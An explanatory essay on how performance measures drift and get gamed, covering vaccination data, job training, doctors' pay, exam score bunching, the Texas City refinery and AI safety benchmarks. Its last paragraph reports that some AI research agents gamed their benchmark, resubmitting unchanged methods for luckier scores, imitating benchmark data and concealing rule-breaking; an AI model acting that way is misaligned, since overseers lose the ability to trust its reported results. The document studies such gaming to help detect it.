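*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* estimated from household surveys that Gavi raised DTP vaccination by about 8 percentage points, and measles vaccination by about 11, in eligible countries. The official figures therefore exaggerated a real improvement. A funder that uses such figures to choose among governments favours those that overstate most as well as those that vaccinate most. Gavi later adopted the gap between official and survey figures as its measure of data quality, and reported that the gap had been stable since 2017.

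### The dispute over randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because they measure impact, as they did for JTPA and the Kenyan teachers' prizes. Critics accept that trials can measure impact but argue that relying on them creates another kind of selection.

Ravallion (2018), in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, argued that insisting on trials biases what researchers choose to evaluate. He wanted them to start from the most pressing gaps in knowledge and then choose a method. A trial needs many people, schools or villages that can be assigned to receive a programme or go without. Bicycles and water-purifying tablets can be assigned this way, but Brookings' *Randomized control trials for development* points out that clean air and national defence cannot, because nobody can say who is getting them and who is not. A trial also could not have tested USAID's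 help with the conventions that wrote Afghanistan's constitution, since there was no comparable group of countries to divide by lottery. The length of a trial limits the choice as well, because a three-year trial can detect only effects that appear within three years.

The economist Angus Deaton, in The India Forum's *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, criticised the research network J-PAL for promoting only randomised trials. He thought this left it open to the charge of caring as much about the method as about poverty. He conceded that J-PAL's members use many other methods in their own work, so the network may be just one branch of a broader effort.

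A bias in what researchers study becomes a bias in what funders support only if funders follow the evidence, which they sometimes do. J-PAL's *When do innovation and evidence change lives?* describes "graduation" programmes, which aim to lift very poor households out of poverty for good. After trials in several countries went well, the large Bangladeshi charity BRAC and other organisations used the results to raise more money. The programmes and their adaptations went on to reach over 2.5 million people. Supporters see this as aid working properly. A critic could reply that an equally valuable programme that couldn't be tested in a randomised trial would have had no such results to show donors.

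Defenders of trials point to their achievements. Economists argued for years over whether to charge poor people for health goods such as mosquito nets, drawing on theory and non-experimental studies. The development researcher Timothy Ogden writes that the argument largely disappeared after the trials. He cites estimates that net distribution has prevented 450 million cases of malaria and 4 million deaths. He acknowledges that this is the kind of anecdote trial researchers usually criticise. The estimates cover all net distribution, including nets that donors would have given away without any trial.

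Another defence is that funders can use evidence without demanding quick success from every grant. USAID's Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) gave grants to pilot, test or expand new ideas. USAID (2022) reported 252 awards worth $172 million and, from an analysis of the early awards, social benefits of $17 for each dollar spent. The economist Michael Kremer co-founded DIV and co-wrote that analysis, so the analysis is not independent. According to the Center for Global Development, he and his co-authors argue that a fund like this should be judged by its whole portfolio. Kremer and Thomas, in *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, add that a few innovations seem to produce most of the benefits, so a fund has to tolerate many failures to find them.

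The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) explains how the fund estimates its minimum return. It divides the total benefits of the few grants that matured fastest by the cost of all its grants. If a fund makes ten grants of £10 million each, and two of them together produce £600 million in measured benefits, it has returned at least £6 for each pound, even if the other eight achieved nothing. This is a reasonable way to find a minimum, but someone who used the same figures to decide which grants to renew would drop the other eight, including any whose benefits were just slower to appear.

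This approach answers the complaint that evidence-based funders are impatient, but not Ravallion's objection, because a fund that requires rigorous tests still has to pass over work that nobody can test that way. However, trials do not favour everything that is easy to count. Attendance at job training is easy to count, but Brookings notes that trials have confirmed the field's disappointing record.

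### Telling bias from a sound preference for evidence

A funder can have good reasons to prefer programmes with evidence. Suppose a tested programme produces £5 of benefit per pound spent, while an untested one would produce £30 if it worked and nothing if it failed. If the untested programme has a 10% chance of working, its expected benefit is £3, so the tested programme is better. At 20%, its expected benefit is £6, and it is better on average. A funder that always picks the tested programme is in effect assuming that the chance is below one in six. That may be sensible if similar programmes have usually failed, but a funder that has never considered the chance is choosing programmes because their results can be counted.

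The reason a programme lacks evidence of benefit also matters. A funder is justified in rejecting a programme that researchers tested carefully and found useless, but not one that nobody has tested or whose benefits are not due for another five years. A funder that renews all of them at the same low rate ignores this difference.

A funder's preference for countable programmes is more likely to be sound if the funder also pays to find out whether its programmes work. USAID did this when it commissioned a study of its democracy programmes, some of them twenty years old. A council could do it more cheaply by choosing a few school-support charities at random, funding them for six years regardless of their early figures, and then testing the children they helped.

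The most direct check would compare programmes that narrowly won renewal with programmes that narrowly lost it, several years later and on the same measure of impact. If the losers mostly had results that were hard to count, and had done as much good per pound as the winners, the funder was choosing badly. This comparison is difficult because someone has to follow up programmes after their grants end, and impact may be harder to estimate when results are hard to count. Natsios's budget shares cannot replace it, since the share of countable programmes would rise whether they were better or just easier to defend.

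Duflo and Kremer, in *Throwing good money after good*, recommend evidence-based funds to get more from aid budgets under renewed pressure. But budget cuts can also speed up the selection of countable programmes. If the council had to cut both renewal rates by 30 percentage points, to 60% for tutoring and 30% for school support, the ratio between them would double each round instead of growing by half. After five rounds, tutoring would make up 97% of what was left.

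## Methods for detecting drift

A programme's own reports rarely reveal drift, and other data help only up to a point. As Courty and Marschke explain in Heckman and colleagues' book on job training, a researcher can often show that staff acted to raise a measure. But showing that the action was a mistake also requires knowing what the same staff would have achieved by doing something else, which nobody can observe. Many studies avoid this problem by looking at misreporting or the timing of reports, where staff plainly raised the number without advancing the goal. Courty and Marschke expect such tricks to waste less than changes in the work itself, which are harder to detect.

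### Comparing gains on two measures

An evaluator who has an audit measure can estimate how much of a gain is score inflation. This takes scores on the rewarded measure and the audit measure, from the same group of people, on at least two dates. The evaluator converts both gains to standard deviations and calculates

inflated share = 1 − (gain on audit measure ÷ gain on rewarded measure).

Suppose the council switches from paying the tutoring charity per session to paying it according to scores on a reading test. Over three years the average score rises by 0.40 standard deviations. A sample of the children also take a different reading test, which the charity never sees, and their average rises by 0.10. The inflated share of the gain is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 75%. The Kentucky results give about the same figure for mathematics and 100% for reading.

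The formula is unreliable when the rewarded gain is small. In the example, if sampling error means the audit gain could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the inflated share is between 62% and 88%. If the rewarded gain were only 0.15, the same range of audit gains would give an inflated share between zero and 67%.

A more serious objection is that the two tests may cover different content. For example, half of the rewarded test may be about non-fiction, which the charity has started to teach well, while the audit test uses only stories. If the children improve by 0.60 on non-fiction and 0.20 on stories, the rewarded score rises by roughly 0.40 and the audit score by 0.20. The formula then gives an inflated share of 50%, even though all of the learning is real. The evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing only questions on content that both tests cover, if there are enough of them. The evaluator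 can also check whether the two scores were already moving apart before the rewards began, since a difference in content would often have caused a gap then too.

Differences in effort or random error can produce the same pattern. Children may try harder on the test that matters to their teachers, as some apparently did in Chicago. Random error also spreads scores more widely, so the same learning looks smaller in standard deviations on a test with more of it. If real differences in reading account for 81% of the variation in scores on the rewarded test and 64% on the audit test, a true gain of 0.40 standard deviations appears as 0.36 on the first (0.40 × √0.81) and 0.32 on the second (0.40 × √0.64). The formula would give 11% inflation where there was none.

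The method can also underestimate the inflated share if the audit test closely resembles the rewarded one, because coaching then raises both scores. For the same reason, the council would spoil its audit test if it started paying for good results on it.

### Checking whether a measure still tracks the goal

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* describes a city that paid residents for rats' tails to reduce the number of rats. Residents soon delivered thousands of tails, but people also began to see live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats to collect more rewards. A tail was decent evidence of a dead rat until the city started paying for tails.

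*A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes a statistical test for distortion. A measure is distorted if its correlation with the goal falls once it is rewarded. The test needs data on both the measure and the goal, for many workers or centres, before and after the reward begins or increases. Such data are hard to find because someone must have recorded the measure before it carried any stakes, and must also be able to measure the goal itself, at least for research.

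In an earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), Courty and Marschke treated any fall in the correlation as gaming. But the correlation can also fall because staff do useful work in the wrong proportions. The later test therefore adds a second part, based on covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together in their own units. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. If overall incentives have not weakened, a fall in covariance indicates gaming.

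In an invented example, the true benefit G has a variance of 1 across many charities. Before the reward, the measure is G plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. Its covariance with G is 1, and its correlation with G is 1/√(1 × 1.25), or 0.89.

Once the council pays charities according to the measure, some game it more than others. The amount of gaming, A, has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to G. The measure is now G + A + noise, so its variance rises to 2.25 and the correlation drops to 0.67. The covariance stays at 1 because this gaming doesn't change the true benefit.

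However, gaming usually takes time. If each unit of gaming reduces true benefit by half a unit, the benefit becomes G − ½A. The measure also falls by that half unit but rises by a whole unit from the gaming, so it becomes G + ½A + noise. The covariance falls to 1 − ¼ = 0.75.

| | Variance of benefit | Variance of measure | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.89 |
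| Gaming that costs no benefit | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Gaming that costs half a unit of benefit | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The condition about incentives matters because a covariance can fall without any gaming. If everyone became less motivated and the charities' true benefits grew more alike, with a variance of 0.75, the covariance would fall to 0.75. The correlation would fall slightly, to 0.87.

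The test also cannot detect gaming when every charity does it equally. If gaming raised every charity's score by the same amount, neither the correlation nor the covariance would change.

Courty and Marschke applied the test to JTPA's switch to measures taken 13 weeks after trainees left. They found some evidence of distortion, but Sloof and van Praag describe that evidence as weak.

### Ruling out a lucky start

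Companies choose their own measures, unlike JTPA centres. If a company picks a measure when its correlation with the share price happens to be high, that correlation may later fall only because it is returning to its usual level (regression to the mean). This fall would look just like distortion.

Sloof and van Praag used a comparison group in their study of American companies that began to pay their top managers according to Economic Value Added (EVA). EVA is operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the company uses. A company that makes $15 million after tax with $100 million of capital, at a charge of 10%, has an EVA of $5 million. They calculated a simple version of EVA from published accounts and used its yearly change as the rewarded measure. They measured the goal by the return to shareholders relative to similar companies.

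One study found 67 companies that had adopted economic value added (EVA), mostly in the mid-1990s, though only about half had enough data for the main comparisons. It first matched each adopter with a company of similar size in the same industry. Before adoption, the correlation between EVA and shareholder return over eight years was already 0.30 among adopters, against 0.01 among the matched companies. Companies seemed to choose EVA when it was tracking shareholder return well, so some later decline in the correlation was likely.

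The researchers therefore made a second comparison, in which they matched each adopter with a company whose earlier correlation was within 0.1 of its own. Regression to the mean should affect both companies in each pair about equally.

| How companies were matched | Years before and after | Adopters' correlation | Others' correlation | Extra fall among adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size | 8 | 0.30 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.32 |
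| Industry and size | 10 | 0.27 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Earlier correlation | 8 | 0.23 to 0.01 | 0.24 to 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Earlier correlation | 10 | 0.26 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.14 | 0.09 |

The estimated distortion was at most half as large when the companies had started with similar correlations, and over ten years it was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at the adopters would have attributed the whole fall to the pay scheme.

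Sloof and van Praag also concluded that managers had gamed EVA, because its covariance with shareholder return fell relative to that of companies that never used it. This evidence is less convincing. With companies matched by industry and size, the adopters' covariance over eight years fell from 1.7 to 0.9, which was not significant, while the others' rose from 1.0 to 4.3. Most of the difference therefore comes from the companies that never used EVA, and the conclusion depends on assuming that the adopters' covariance would otherwise have risen as much.

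Managers could plausibly game EVA by moving profits between years or turning down investments that would pay off slowly. Sloof and van Praag cite earlier research that found companies that adopted EVA sold more assets and made fewer new investments, though it is hard to say whether that hurt the companies. Sloof and van Praag do not argue for dropping EVA, which may still be less distorted than the alternatives.

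### Rewarded and unrewarded care in British general practice

When an organisation records many activities but pays for only some, an evaluator can check whether the unpaid ones decline. This requires several years of records from before the payments began, to show how each activity was already changing.

Suppose that in the three years before a payment scheme began, family doctors gave a check that the scheme would not reward to 60%, 62% and 64% of the patients who needed it. On that trend, the rate would reach 66%, 68% and 70% in the next three years. If it instead reached 66%, 67% and 67%, a larger share of patients would be getting the check than before the scheme, but by the third year the rate would be three points below the trend.

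The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which started in 2004, ties a substantial part of British family doctors' pay to quality targets. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) used records from the General Practice Research Database to follow 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme rewarded.

Care improved on all the indicators between 2001 and 2007. Medical Xpress' *Study raises concern over 'unintended consequences' of GP reward scheme* (2011) reports that rewarded care improved significantly in the first year and then levelled off. Unrewarded care kept to its earlier rate of improvement in the first year, so an evaluation that stopped then would have found no harm. By the third year, it was significantly worse than the earlier trend predicted. Doran and colleagues concluded that the gains in rewarded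 care seemed to have led to small losses in unrewarded care.

The result depends heavily on the projected trend. Improvement often slows as an activity approaches 100% of patients, so a straight line drawn through the early years can predict more than anyone could achieve. Doran and colleagues used a log-linear trend instead. Critics objected that the study had no control group. The researchers agreed that a trial would have been better, but replied that the government had introduced the scheme everywhere at once, which left nobody to compare with.

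A later review of research on the scheme, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, also found some evidence of small declines in unrewarded care after three years. This is not independent confirmation if the review draws on the same practices. The review also found signs of a ceiling in rewarded care, which improved less where doctors had already been doing well.

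Another explanation is that doctors changed what they wrote down. Coleman (2010) argues in *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?* that payments for advising smokers to quit merely made doctors more likely to record the advice. Conversely, doctors busy filling in the rewarded boxes may still do unrewarded work but record less of it, which the database would show as a decline in care.

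Scotland stopped the payments in 2016 and England kept them, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* reports that documented care in Scotland fell relative to England on 12 of 16 indicators after one year. After three years it was lower on 10 of the 16, by more than 20 percentage points for two complex activities. This is good evidence that the payments affected the records, but it doesn't show whether care itself got worse or only record-keeping did. The study also covers only care that doctors had once been paid for, not work that the scheme had always left out.

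An evaluator can also miss drift when an unrewarded activity improves. If better reading helps children with science, as may have happened in the Indian bonus trial, science scores can rise even though teachers spend less time on the unrewarded subject.

### Scores that bunch above a pass mark

When a reward depends on reaching a threshold score, manipulation often produces too few scores just below the threshold and too many just above it. An evaluator can detect this from the individual scores alone, without measuring the goal. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to the distribution of scores further from the threshold, which estimates what the results would have looked like without manipulation, and compare it with the actual number of scores near the threshold.

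If the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 100 pupils at each score from 60 to 64, but only 60 pupils get each score, 200 of the expected 500 are missing. If there are also about 200 more pupils than expected at 65, someone has probably raised 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found a pattern like this in the Regents Examinations, which pupils in New York State must pass to graduate from high school. The important pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100, depending on the type of diploma. Teachers marked their own school's papers, including essays. Schools had to re-mark any mathematics or science paper that scored between 60 and 64.

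Using records on about 1.1 million pupils in New York City, Dee and colleagues estimated that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have been just below a pass mark. These inflated scores made up about 6% of all the tests taken. Teachers at every school inflated some scores, but the rate was 24% of borderline scores at a school near the bottom of the range and almost 60% at one near the top.

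Bunching can have other causes. University students tend to finish just above grade boundaries, according to a study that Courty and Marschke discuss, probably because they work harder when a better grade is within reach. New York pupils could not easily aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted correct answers into the final score. The researchers adjusted for the spikes that this chart could produce when two different numbers of correct answers converted to the same score. Pupils who retake an exam until they pass would also bunch above the pass mark, so the researchers counted only each pupil's first attempt.

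The best evidence came from two rule changes. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the pass mark, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it moved marking to central sites, where teachers marked papers from other schools, and the bunching disappeared. Pupils' effort and the score scale would not have changed suddenly enough to explain these drops.

Bunching does not show why people manipulate scores. Dee and colleagues found that the pressure New York schools faced from federal and city rating systems could not explain the manipulation. They think teachers mainly wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of failing. Having a score raised made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma, perhaps because pupils moved on without learning the basics.

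Looking for bunching works only near a threshold. A school that coaches its pupils all year can raise every score without creating a bump in the distribution. Evaluators can also look for bunching in time, as they did with JTPA centres at the end of the financial year. Courty and Marschke cite research showing that companies' sales vary more at the end of the financial year, when companies calculate sales staff's bonuses. But staff may have held back paperwork or worked harder for a few weeks, and evaluators cannot tell which from the sales figures alone.

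### Suspicious answer patterns

In a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago teachers who had changed their pupils' answers or given them the right ones. They needed each child's answer to each question and scores from more than one year, which is much more detailed data than a bunching test needs.

The method, as Heckman and colleagues' book describes it, combines two signs of cheating. One is an unexpected swing in a class's scores, such as a large jump that disappears the following year. The other is an unlikely pattern of answers, such as several weak pupils giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. Either can happen by chance, but honest classes should rarely show both.

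For instance, if 5% of honest classes show an unusual swing and 5% show unusual answers, and the two are unrelated, only 0.25% should show both, or two or three classes in a thousand. If an evaluator finds 50 in a thousand, most of them need another explanation, though nobody can be sure which ones.

According to Dee and colleagues, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating took place in roughly 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms, and that small changes in incentives strongly affected its frequency. The link to incentives matters because strange answers don't always come from people chasing a reward. Research in southern Italy attributed manipulated scores to teachers who were careless or lazy when copying out answer sheets. An unusual teaching method could also lead a whole class to get the same questions right and wrong.

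The test cannot catch ordinary drift. A teacher who drops every topic that rarely comes up in the exam produces perfectly normal answer sheets.

### Auditing activities

All of these methods infer what staff did from results such as scores, care records or share prices. Drift is a change in activities, so observing it directly requires a record of those activities. In an activity audit, an evaluator lists what a programme spends its money or staff time on each year and classifies each item by how easy it is to count and how much it matters to the goal.

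An audit of the tutoring charity over five years might look like this.

| Share of staff hours | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important and easy to count (full tutoring sessions) | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| Important and hard to count (planning lessons, calling parents) | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Less important and easy to count (drop-in homework hour) | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| Less important and hard to count (internal meetings) | 10% | 8% | 6% |

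Countable work has grown from 50% of staff hours to 74%, but the charity might have had good reason to give more tutoring. The homework hour, which matters less, has more than doubled its share of hours while the shares for planning and calls to parents have halved, which is stronger evidence of drift. The session count would rise with or without drift, and the children's reading scores might take years to reflect the change.

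The audit requires timesheets, diaries or accounts that use the same categories every year. Otherwise, a reorganisation that moves parents' calls into "tutoring support" would look like drift, or hide it. Ideally, at least two people also classify the activities separately, without knowing which year each list comes from, because people who expect drift are likely to see it.

Judging importance is the hardest part, though outside evidence is sometimes available. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared what the British doctors' scheme paid for each of 28 activities with published estimates of how many lives, or years of healthy life, each could save, and found no relationship. An auditor could use such estimates to classify doctors' time without relying on the scheme's own priorities.

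Without such evidence, a classification can be badly wrong. JTPA officials dropped the measure of cost per job to encourage longer training, and research by Gerald Marschke later confirmed that centres then offered more classroom vocational courses. Those courses produced the smallest earnings gains of the main types of training, and the programme's impact on earnings fell. An auditor who agreed with the officials would still have recorded a shift toward important work.

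Activities also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. If the local school starts calling the parents of absent children itself, the charity can reasonably stop. The auditor can check whether work changed in the same way at similar charities that never had to report sessions. The auditor can also check when the change began, since a decline in calls to parents that started two years before the council asked for session counts must have had another cause.

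Staff should not carry out the audit alone. They know the work best, but they also know what the council hopes to see, and they can relabel hours on a timesheet as easily as sessions in a register. In the Kenyan prize trial, pupils did not confirm their teachers' reports of extra homework. Even honest staff can mislead an auditor if surrogation has led them to rate sessions as their most important work.

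An outside observer avoids some of this by visiting at random times and noting what each person is doing. With six staff and 20 visits a year, the observer collects 120 observations. If these are roughly independent, they would be enough to detect a fall in the important, hard-to-count work from 40% of staff time to 20%, but not from 40% to 35%. People may behave differently while someone is watching, so unannounced visits are better than scheduled ones. Observers can also notice things that timesheets don't record, such as a session that now ends after forty minutes or two children sharing a tutor.

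## What safety programmes choose to count, in industry and in AI

Most methods for detecting drift compare the measure with a later result, such as how well children read. Safety programmes may wait decades for such a result, because the harm they exist to prevent is rare. Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year. It then has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. If neglect doubles the yearly risk to 4%, that chance falls only to 66%, so a decade without an explosion is weak evidence that the plant is safe. Managers who have to report on safety every year need to count something that happens more often, and in heavy industry they have usually counted injuries.

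### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, and faulty instruments did not show the level rising. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the liquid escaped through an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The dead were all contractors in or near temporary offices, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the equipment that overflowed.

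Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP mainly measured personal safety, using a standard American statistic called the recordable injury rate:

rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 employees. It excludes deaths. American employers already have to record these injuries, and they can compare the rate across sites of different sizes.

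In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan. Safety accounted for 10% of the bonus and cost control for 50%. The refinery also collected figures on process safety, such as what share of the repairs and other changes called for by safety reviews had been completed, but by then these figures no longer affected anyone's bonus.

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The table combines the Board's figures for action items with other figures from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007).

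| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported leaks of hazardous material | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Process safety action items completed | 95% | – | 79% |
| Reported near misses | 701 | 1,292 | 1,801 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

Reported leaks rose by 52% in two years. Better reporting may explain some of this, since staff also reported more than twice as many near misses. Not every indicator was getting worse. Overdue inspections had fallen a long way from 8,050 in 2000, though the categories behind that total changed. But in 2004 a ruptured pipe caused a fire that cost $30 million, and three workers died in two other accidents.

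In July 2004, two months after one of those deaths, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that their injury rate, which excludes deaths, was the best ever. BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved, according to the company's vice-president for health and safety in refining.

The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. BP really had reduced injuries, so the rate was a reasonably good measure of personal safety, but explosions are too rare to affect it much. The panel quotes a passage saying that injury figures "tell us nothing about how well major hazards are being managed". BP should have known this from three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. The panel did not think BP was unusual in relying too heavily on injury rates, and was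 not surprised, since American regulators required companies to record only injuries.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to preventing rare disasters.

### Whether counting injuries made the refinery more dangerous

Drift requires a shift in the work as well as a misleading measure, and there is some evidence that the refinery shifted its efforts toward preventing injuries and away from preventing explosions. In 2004, staff recorded 48,000 observations under an expanded programme to correct unsafe behaviour, which did not usually examine equipment or management decisions. After the serious accidents that year, managers' plans still concentrated on getting workers to follow rules.

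The evidence with the clearest dates comes from the Texas City refinery, where the share of action items completed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since 2003, when the company removed it from the bonus formula. This is one manager's explanation for a change at one refinery, without a comparison group like the one England provided when Scotland stopped its payments to family doctors.

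Budget cuts are a plausible alternative explanation, since a refinery that is short of money may leave repairs undone whatever its bonus formula. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, before the bonus formula changed. BP then sought a 25% cut in fixed costs, and in October 2002 its head of refining said the business was in "crisis mode".

Cost pressure and selective counting could also have made each other worse. Managers who have to cut something have a reason to cut work whose neglect will not show in this year's figures. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees shortly before the explosion thought this was happening. They believed managers watched personal safety closely because it "counted" for or against them at the time, while the consequences of neglected equipment might come "on someone else's watch".

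Near misses also went uncounted. The unit that exploded had had eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system. Staff recorded five as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any database, and the company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. A refinery that examined near misses carefully would have had more to learn from than one explosion every few decades.

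### What makes an AI safety test easy to run

AI developers face a similar difficulty, because some of the harms they want to prevent are rare and others have never happened. They often rely on a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI systems.

A developer might have a list of 500 requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as one for instructions to make a poison. A script sends the requests, another program marks each reply as a refusal or not, and the developer reports that the chatbot refused 96% of them. Because the requests are fixed, the developer can repeat the test on every new version and compare the result with a rival's. Nobody has to read the replies, so the test is cheap and quick. The result is a single percentage, which fits easily into a table.

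These conveniences also limit what the test can detect. A fixed list leaves out requests that nobody has thought of. The grading program may count a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if the harmful instructions follow. And a percentage gives the same weight to a mild insult as to a working recipe for poison. A team of experts could spend weeks investigating odd behaviour and judging how much each failure matters, but that would cost far more, and another team might not get the same result.

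In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of risk 210 safety benchmarks cover. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether people understand how it arises.

| What the benchmark tests | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks with predetermined triggers | A fixed list of prompts designed to make a model break its rules | 170 |
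| New forms of known risks | A program that keeps varying such prompts to find ones that work | 33 |
| Problems familiar to machine-learning researchers but rarely tested as safety risks | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had anticipated | Herd behaviour among several AI systems | 2 |

Fixed tests of known risks make up 81% of the total. Yu and colleagues describe the usual prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". Only 72 of the benchmarks came with a clear statement of the risks they left out.

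The scoring is just as uniform, with 166 of the 210 benchmarks using a pass or fail rate as their main or only result. A chatbot that responds to 20 of 1,000 prompts with insults would score 98%, and so would one that produces 17 insults and three sets of usable instructions for a poison. Safety engineers would try to account for the severity of each failure as well as its likelihood, but only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way, for instance by drawing on earlier research or an industry standard. The rest rely on the designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

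A pass rate also depends on how often each kind of request appears in the test, which may differ greatly from how often people make it. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each kind of request that a model does not refuse by how common that kind is in real use. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests in each of two categories, but people make one kind once in 1,000 queries and the other once in 20. The estimated rate of harmful replies is 5 per 100,000 queries for the rarer kind and 250 for the more common kind. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the benchmark's prompts match what people really ask.

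A survey from a single date can show an imbalance, but it can't show drift because it doesn't measure change over time. If fixed tests of known risks made up 95% of safety benchmarks five years ago, the field has moved toward open-ended testing. If they made up 60%, it has moved away from it.

A survey of benchmarks may also exaggerate the imbalance in safety work as a whole. A benchmark is by definition a fixed set of tasks, so the survey will find few open-ended searches even if developers carry out many. It also gives equal weight to a test that every large company runs and one that nobody has used since publication.

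### Whether a safety score measures safety

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A benchmark for honesty, for example, has low construct validity if models score well on it mainly because they know more facts.

Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on AI benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). Without these, readers can easily mistake noise for progress. If one model passes 96% of 200 prompts and another passes 94%, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about four points, treating the results as separate random samples. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so the figure for safety benchmarks alone may differ. Better statistics would also not solve the larger problem that a precise score can still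 measure the wrong property.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined language models' results on several general tests into one capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, so a developer could report a higher safety score after training a larger model, even if nobody had worked on safety. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress as progress in safety.

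Like JTPA's performance measures, such a score records an outcome. The impact of safety research is only the part of the rise that better models alone would not have produced. The outcome may still be welcome, since a more capable model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer in that respect. But a funder who judged safety teams by such a score would reward them for other people's work.

Scores on some safety benchmarks did not rise with capability, and researchers have since tried to design more benchmarks of this kind. MASK, which Ren and other researchers released in 2025, separates lies from mistakes by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to the same question in neutral conditions. The researchers found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and judged that researchers had still not described the relationship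 between capability and safety well, partly because developers test their systems under such different conditions.

### Whether research follows the score

Benchmarks may influence which problems researchers work on as well as how they report results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give an unusually clear account of choosing problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They wanted to know whether AI agents could do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information.

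One of their reasons was that public benchmarks already existed for many such failures. They contrast these failures with problems that are hard to score, such as scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check) and getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can verify the answer. Their other reasons were that fixing common failures takes a lot of researchers' time, and that giving this work to AI agents is comparatively safe because fixes are judged by a benchmark rather than by a person's impression.

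The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small language model, tried them and saw the scores. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

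closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

They then took the geometric mean across the three to five benchmarks for that failure. With two benchmarks, this is the square root of the product of the two fractions. Suppose the original scores are 60% and 50%. A method that raises them to 80% and 60% closes 0.5 and 0.2 of the gaps to 100%, so it scores √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.32. A method that raises the first to 100% and leaves the second at 50% scores √(1 × 0), or 0.

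This scoring rule prevents one kind of effort reallocation, because an agent gains nothing by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and they hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents to use as an audit measure. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. In most cases, the methods the researchers selected for further testing also reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

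When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is direct evidence that a narrower target can inflate scores, and that a varied set of tests can reduce this inflation. The researchers also detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or concealed that they had broken a rule.

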